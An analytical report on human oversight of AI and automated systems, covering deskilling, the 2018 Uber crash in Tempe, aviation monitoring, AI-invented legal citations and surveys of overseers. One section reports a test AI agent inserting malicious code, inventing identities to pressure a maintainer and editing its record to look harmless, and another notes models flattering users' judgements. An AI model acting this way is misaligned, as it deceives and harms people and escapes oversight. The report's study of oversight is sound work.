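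Both letters about the Polish study recommend scheduled work without AI, but neither cites a trial showing that this preserves skill. After AI was introduced, the doctors in the study still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than most employers would allow, yet their detection rate in those examinations was lower than before. If AI caused the fall, regular work without AI did not prevent it. Practice might help more if the doctors learned afterwards what they had missed.

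Simulators can provide that feedback. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. The review is about learning skills, so it doesn't show whether simulation helps people keep them while working with AI. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures.

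Employers could also change how people use AI from day to day. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on their own thinking led them to hand fewer questions to an AI assistant. It also notes that assistants that withhold answers have so far prevented loss of skill, but have not made people more skilled than those who learned without AI.

Periodic tests without AI reveal when a skill is fading, but they do not preserve it. The tests need supervision, because people may use AI anyway. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI still used it, despite a warning in one of the studies.

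van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. A hospital could do this by giving each radiologist two comparable sets of archived scans every year, one with the CT tool and one without, and including bleeds that the tool is known to miss in both. If she begins to miss those bleeds in both sets, she needs practice at reading scans. If she misses them only when the tool is on, she can still recognise them but has stopped looking where it leaves no mark.

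## Accident inquiries and court records

An overseer can keep her skill and still miss a failure because she is looking elsewhere. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

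### Six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame. The table follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
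| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
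| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid violent stops for false alarms. It gave the operator no alert during that second. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

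Vasquez was therefore the last defence. The alarm came far too late to help her, so she could have prevented the crash only by watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

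Poor training does not explain the crash. Vasquez had completed a three-week programme that included exercises with dummy jaywalkers, a written test and a driving test. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and could take control at any moment by braking or steering. The NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. On paper, she had the competence, training and authority that Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires.

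When Vasquez started training, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, after a tablet made the recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change put more demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. That is plausible, but the NTSB did not compare how often operators missed hazards before and after the change, and in several experiments adding a partner did little to improve detection. A colleague in the car might have helped mainly by discouraging the operator from watching television.

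Uber could have discovered the problem without a second operator. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and didn't require anyone to check whether she watched the road.

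The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

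Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The outcome resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone" in that Uber received no criminal punishment for its part in the crash. But Vasquez was also partly responsible, since she had a clear view of the road, knew her duty and was able to brake.

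Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited drivers to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and required them to recertify every year. These were sensible responses to what went wrong, but Uber also restricted testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so a better safety record there would not show which change had helped.

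The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing operators' inattention before testing on public roads. The AI Act requires deployers to support their overseers, but not to plan for what happens when an overseer stops paying attention.

### The pilot who monitors

Airlines have a much more developed version of the overseer's job. In a two-pilot airliner, one pilot flies, often through the autopilot, while the other monitors the aircraft's path, its systems and the flying pilot's actions. They commonly swap roles between flights. The monitoring pilot makes set callouts, for example 1,000 feet before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, and is supposed to challenge mistakes. If the flying pilot does not respond, many airlines' procedures require the monitoring pilot to take control. Airlines also check pilots' skills regularly and train crews to share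 work and speak up, which they call crew resource management.

Monitoring pilots still miss errors. The NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 and identified 302 crew errors. In 31 of the accidents (84%), a crew member failed to notice or challenge another's error. The unchallenged error was most often a captain's failure to take an action the situation required.

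The 84% doesn't measure how often monitoring fails, because the NTSB's sample left out every flight on which a monitoring pilot caught the error in time. The NTSB started with 293 accidents, kept the 75 that had received a major investigation, and then chose the 37 in which it had blamed the crew at least in part.

Suppose crews make 1,000 errors, each of which will cause an accident unless the monitoring pilot catches it. If monitors catch 990, there will be ten accidents. If they catch only 500, there will be 500. Investigators will find a monitoring failure in every accident in both cases, although the catch rate is 99% in one and 50% in the other.

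Accident records can be more informative when compared with a baseline. The captain was flying in over 80% of the 37 accidents, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the pilots alternated. This suggests that crews are more likely to have an accident when the junior pilot has to correct the senior one. But captains may choose to fly when the weather is bad, so harder flights may explain some of the excess.

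Observing ordinary flights avoids the problem of studying only accidents. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines from the cockpit for *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) and recorded 899 deviations from procedure. The crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, only 18% of them.

| Type of deviation | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
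| Flying the aircraft, planning and communicating | 314 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

These figures understate how well crews catch dangerous errors. Berman recorded even trivial deviations, including 140 late or missing "1,000 feet to go" calls, and pilots may let a harmless lapse pass to keep the cockpit friendly. In a sample of about half the flights, 89% of deviations had no noticeable consequence. Crews caught 36% of errors in an earlier observational programme and 63% in a simulator study. Berman also worked alone, so nobody could check how consistently he recorded events. Still, some of the missed deviations were serious. Monitoring pilots omitted required callouts on 11 approaches where the aircraft was not properly stabilised for landing, and eight of those were still unstable after the last point at which the crew should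 have corrected them.

Authority seems to affect how many errors a monitor catches. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, compared with 12.1% for first officers. Both had an official duty to speak up, but the first officer had to correct a superior. Captains also tend to have more experience, which may explain part of the difference. Likewise, if a hospital asks a junior doctor to overrule a system chosen by the head of department, giving her formal authority may not be enough to make her use it.

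Dismukes and Berman also describe an accident in which trained monitors had several chances to catch a fault. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressurisation set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots missed the setting during their preflight preparations and on two checklists. When the cabin pressure alarm sounded during the climb, they apparently mistook it for a warning about the aircraft's take-off settings. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen while the autopilot flew the programmed route. About three hours later the engines stopped, and all 121 people on board died.

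An earlier alarm would have helped Vasquez, but the Helios pilots had an alarm and misunderstood it. An overseer needs to understand a warning as well as receive it. The Helios accident also shows that repeated checks by the same people may add little protection, because a crew that expects a switch to be in the right position can miss the error each time.

### Whether aviation's changes helped

In 2003, the US Federal Aviation Administration added guidance on monitoring to its advice on standard procedures. Many airlines then changed the second pilot's title from "pilot not flying" to "monitoring pilot", which makes clear that this pilot has a job to do. They also wrote at least some of the duties into their manuals.

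There is little evidence that these changes made monitors catch more errors. Dismukes and Berman published their observations seven years after the guidance and concluded that the industry's efforts "appear to be falling short". They had no comparable observations from before 2003, so monitoring may have improved from an even lower level.

The fall in airline deaths also doesn't prove that an overseer with defined duties will catch most errors. According to the NTSB's 1994 review, US passenger deaths fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, long before the new guidance. Aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control have also improved, so a later fall could have many causes. Aviation is still a good model for how to define an overseer's duties.

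Dismukes and Berman recommend giving pilots detailed feedback on their monitoring, assessing it more thoroughly during routine flight checks, and reinforcing the duty to challenge. The experiments on individual feedback support the first recommendation more strongly than the accident record does.

### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Lawyers have a stronger personal duty to check AI output than most overseers. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who breaks this rule. An AI's invented citations should also be easy to catch, because a lawyer can look up a case and find that it does not exist. A radiologist, by contrast, may study a scan for minutes and still be unsure whether it shows blood.

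*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first widely publicised judgment on the problem. Lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and accepted its answer, and another signed the filing without checking the cases. The judge held that lawyers may use AI but must ensure that what they file is accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

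Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that AI-tainted filings have persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses for lawyers. Many people had expected the publicity to deter others. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had hoped the story would "inoculate" lawyers, and called that assumption naive.

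The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps the main record, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

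Of 50 cases that Charlotin listed for the two weeks to 6 May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Nine of the lawyers' cases included a payment, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. In the others, courts issued warnings, demanded explanations, ordered training or struck out briefs. A typical penalty is modest for a law firm, though the public embarrassment may do more harm.

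Georgia's Supreme Court was stricter in one of the remaining cases, suspending a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and cancelling the trial court's order. The database lists the case under both prosecutor and judge, which suggests that two trained readers missed the invented citations.

Lawyers still need to check the output of specialised legal research products. In three of the 18 lawyers' cases, the named tool was such a product rather than a general chatbot. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in these products.

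The growing total does not show that penalties have failed to deter lawyers, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Suppose they file 100,000 such briefs in one year, and 1% contain an invented case. The next year they check more carefully and only 0.2% do, but they file a million. The number of bad briefs still doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented cases, which would raise the count even if lawyers' behaviour had not changed. A falling count would not prove deterrence either, since the AI might have improved.

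The cases do show that a personal duty, professional training and the threat of a fine do not make every lawyer perform even a simple check. In 2026, Florida adopted a rule requiring filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. Researchers could reasonably test whether such rules help by looking up every citation in random samples of briefs from before and after the rule, both in Florida and in states without one. This would cost much less than measuring missed bleeds, because software could do most of the checking.

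### A catch that reached the record

In July 2026, the maintainer of an open-source software project refused a code change from an AI agent. The agent came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent tried to insert malicious code into the project while working on a cybersecurity challenge. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer still refused.

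AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so these numbers do not measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

The malicious code could not enter the project without approval, so a maintainer who was unsure could wait or ask questions. In Tempe, the car would hit Herzberg unless Vasquez acted within seconds. An organisation that can choose between these arrangements should ensure that the safe outcome follows if the overseer does nothing. Even then, a tired reviewer may approve requests by habit, and delay can do harm in an emergency department.

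The agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI, which was running the test, did not discover it until 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, and has said it will introduce some. It also warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

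A single refusal doesn't show how often maintainers catch malicious code, just as a single crash doesn't show how often test drivers miss pedestrians. The refusal became public only because AISI was investigating its own failure to contain the agents. If the maintainer had rejected similar code from an unknown sender, there would probably have been no official report. If a maintainer had approved the code without noticing it was malicious, there might also have been no record, unless the code later caused visible harm.

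Accident records leave out the failures that people catch, for the same reason. If Vasquez had looked up three seconds earlier and braked, the NTSB would not have investigated. Uber's list of 37 crashes and incidents includes one successful intervention, in which an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle, but only because the test car then hit a parked car. Even Berman, who set out to record good performance in the cockpit, found pilots' mistakes easier to observe than the things they simply did right.

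Uber already had most of what it needed to measure how well its operators caught hazards. After taking control, operators could press an icon on the tablet to mark the event as critical, and cameras recorded the road and the driver. The company could have reviewed those events and a random sample of the remaining footage to estimate how many hazards its operators caught and how many they missed but got past by luck. It would also have seen how often they looked at their phones.

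## Surveys and interviews on time, knowledge and power to intervene

Logs and accident reports record what overseers did, but rarely whether they had time to check or felt free to object. To learn that, researchers have to ask overseers or watch them work. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink divides the AI Act's oversight requirements into those concerning overseers' authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. Interviews are most useful for studying the working environment, because job descriptions leave out conditions such as a backlog of work.

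Few people in these studies hold the post the Act describes. Most are developers, doctors, caseworkers or recruiters who check a system's output as part of another job.

### Time to check

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which 12 students and academics with grading experience acted as overseers. Each had 20 minutes to check the points an AI had given to 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves, then realised they could not finish. Some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

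The researchers chose the time limit, so the workshops show how people respond to a shortage of time, not how common shortages are. If a careful check takes a minute, an overseer has time to check 20 of the 82 answers. If she picks them at random, she will catch at most about a quarter of the errors on average. She could catch up to 60% of the errors if she knew enough about the AI to pick the 20 answers that contain that share.

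Developers who supervise AI agents have more control over their time, but Dhanorkar and colleagues found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in mid-2025. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which reduced the need to watch. Reviewing the finished code was harder. An agent fixing one fault may change code elsewhere, so developers felt they had to reread everything after each fix. For a 400-line change that needs three rounds of fixes, that would mean reading 1,600 lines in total.

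Child-welfare caseworkers also need time to gather their own evidence. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports that frustration with tools that ignored the agency's constraints came up in 16 of 20 interviews and 32 of 39 consultations about children's cases. One assessment required caseworkers to interview foster parents, relatives and teachers. The consultations make the complaints more convincing because caseworkers there were not simply answering a researcher's questions.

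*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that this conflict is built into general-purpose AI. A police force adopts it to save analysts' time, but properly checking its analysis takes that same time and expertise. The argument is persuasive when the checker has to redo the work, but less so when checking is quick, as when a lawyer looks up a citation.

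### Knowledge of the system's weaknesses

The workshop participants wanted to know how confident the AI was in each grade and what it tended to get wrong. One said that knowing so little about the system made it harder to switch from grading to overseeing. Some developers also knew too little about their systems. One used an agent that another team had set up, and did not choose the underlying model.

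Doctors can learn how a system tends to behave by using it for years. Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 Stockholm physicians who read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) daily or almost daily. All of them routinely saw interpretations by older, conventional software. Several trusted it to recognise a normal recording, while others complained of false alarms. None had used the newer AI systems at work, so their views on those are forecasts. An overseer of a new product starts without experience of how it behaves, and a software update can make some of what an overseer has learned obsolete.

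Organisations may not know a system's weaknesses either. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) conducted 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the only law-enforcement provider interviewed and one of the two law-enforcement deployers knew of no particular risks to fundamental rights. The other deployer, which used a tool that rates prisoners' risk, said audits had found no bias, but an expert told FRA that the tool appeared to rate Roma prisoners as higher risk. We can't tell from the interviews who was right, but staff who heard only the deployer's account would have no reason to look for bias.

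### Permission to override and the price of doing so

An overseer with formal authority can reject an AI's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the practical condition that overriding the AI should not harm her career when her employer measures how many cases she completes. This is a design principle rather than a research finding, but a British immigration tool illustrates the need for it.

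The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement. Officials may accept or reject each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection, so a hasty acceptance is harder to undo.

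The Home Office replied, according to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff have no targets for how many they accept or reject. Staff could still have targets for how many cases they finish, which Privacy International calls "punishing". The group campaigns against such tools, and the documents it describes show the rules but not how often officials accept a recommendation they doubt.

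An invented example shows how such rules can cancel the benefit of training. An official must finish 60 cases in a 480-minute working day. Reading a case takes seven minutes, and explaining a rejection takes another 15. Six of the recommendations are wrong, and she never rejects a correct one. Reading all 60 cases takes 420 minutes, which leaves her time to reject only four of the six wrong recommendations.

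| | Wrong recommendations she recognises | Rejections she has time for | Wrong recommendations she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After training | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| After training, with a five-minute explanation | 6 | 12 | 6 |

After training, she knows of two more mistakes but can stop them only by missing her target. Her employer could shorten the explanation required for a rejection or count each rejection as more than one case. Abolishing the explanation would make it harder for a reviewer to tell good rejections from bad ones. Asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances too would give her less incentive to accept just to avoid writing an explanation.

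### After an override

One of the Stockholm physicians said that whoever signs off an AI's reading should be responsible if the diagnosis is wrong. Although this applies equally whether the doctor accepts or rejects the reading, only a doctor who accepts a wrong reading can share the blame by pointing out that the AI made the same mistake. Allgårdh and colleagues did not test whether this difference affects doctors' decisions. A hospital could reduce the difference by reviewing wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected readings in the same way.

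Correcting an AI can also feel unkind. A workshop participant who looked for answers the AI had graded too generously felt bad about lowering students' grades. The Greek teachers in the grading experiment likewise corrected generous grades less than harsh ones.

Developers often lose work when they intervene. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A stop button satisfies the law, but people will hesitate to press it if they lose an hour's progress each time.

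In Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, the call screener who handles a report has the best information about it but may need a supervisor to act on her doubts. For some risk scores, the software preselects a decision, such as not investigating when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override these defaults and regularly do, the county's human services department reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

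### The people around the overseer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people, not only on how one person deals with a machine. Banks builds on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who find that experts in fields such as radiology, policing and law produce their expertise by interacting with others. If a radiologist's skill depends partly on discussing hard scans with colleagues, she will catch fewer errors when those discussions stop, even if she was well trained.

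Banks discusses how professionals who use AI relate to each other, to its developers and to the people their decisions affect. A system that appears certain may discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that endorsed their judgements. Developers need to see how professionals work, and professionals can help correct data and monitor the model.

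The claim that AI will reduce consultation among colleagues is a prediction. The study of language models measured agreement with users, not whether professionals consulted each other less, and a CT tool that marks bleeds does not adjust its output to agree with its user. Other evidence fits the broader argument. Some workshop participants wanted to discuss unusual answers with fellow overseers, and one child-welfare supervisor went through an assessment tool with caseworkers to decide what to do next.

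Closer relationships can also weaken checking. One workshop participant felt safer because responsibility for the outcome was shared, and in experiments by Cymek and colleagues, people who shared a monitoring task checked less. An employer can keep the benefit of closer relationships without weakening checking by having overseers discuss confirmed errors together but check cases separately and receive individual feedback.

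Banks's account also shows a limit of Article 26(2), which concerns the person the deployer appoints. A hospital could appoint a competent radiologist and still give her no way to reach the developer when the tool keeps missing the same kind of bleed.

### What organisations report about themselves

Employers can believe that they have human oversight when they do not. The regulator ICO's 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence from over 30 employers about automated recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed candidates' scores and chose whom to advance. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice these employers were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

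In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every candidate's score, but she gave priority to those rated "green" and only glanced at those rated "red" before rejecting them. The employer may discover at the interview that the tool overrated someone, but nobody finds out if it underrated someone. The manager already knew the rule, so repeating it would achieve little unless she also had time to follow it.

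SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that the employers had volunteered. They may therefore have been more confident of their compliance than most, and the sample is too small and selective to give a national rate. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

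FRA found that organisations relied heavily on human oversight to protect fundamental rights. They described using instructions and training videos, and telling staff that they held final responsibility. It was unclear how well most of the organisations' safeguards worked or whether anyone had tested them. van der Have (2025), presenting the same research, dates the fieldwork to 2024, before the AI Act's literacy and oversight duties applied, so the interviews cover preparation for those duties rather than compliance with them.

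Professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reported that compliance teams often lacked the technical knowledge to assess AI risks, and that people in oversight roles could have reasons to put business interests first. Training might fix the lack of knowledge, but fixing the conflict of interest requires changing whom overseers report to or what their employer rewards.

AI literacy is also uneven among public-sector staff. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that frontline workers used generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but knew less about the rules. It recruited respondents through the online panel Prolific and did not weight the results, so it may over-represent workers who are comfortable with technology. Much of the use came from individuals adopting tools themselves, and an employer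 can't appoint an overseer for a tool it doesn't know its staff are using.

### Confidence and performance

Interviews can uncover AI errors that people caught but that never reached an official record. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary was completely different in meaning from the original. The social worker noticed only because she read the summary, and the participant thought the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

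But interviews can't measure how many wrong summaries other social workers passed on. Two overseers who each remember catching ten errors last month would give similar accounts, even if the AI made 12 errors in one office and 100 in the other, so that one overseer caught 83% and the other 10%.

People also both overestimate and underestimate their own performance. All 20 clinicians interviewed after the knee-scan experiment denied that the AI had misled them. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment lost confidence in their judgements, though these were as accurate as before. Some Stockholm physicians saw a human check as a defence against faulty AI suggestions, but Allgårdh and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which primary care physicians misclassified cardiac events in nearly half of cases.

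Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Similar answers are reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Another developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but someone who couldn't tell good Go code from bad might have said the same.
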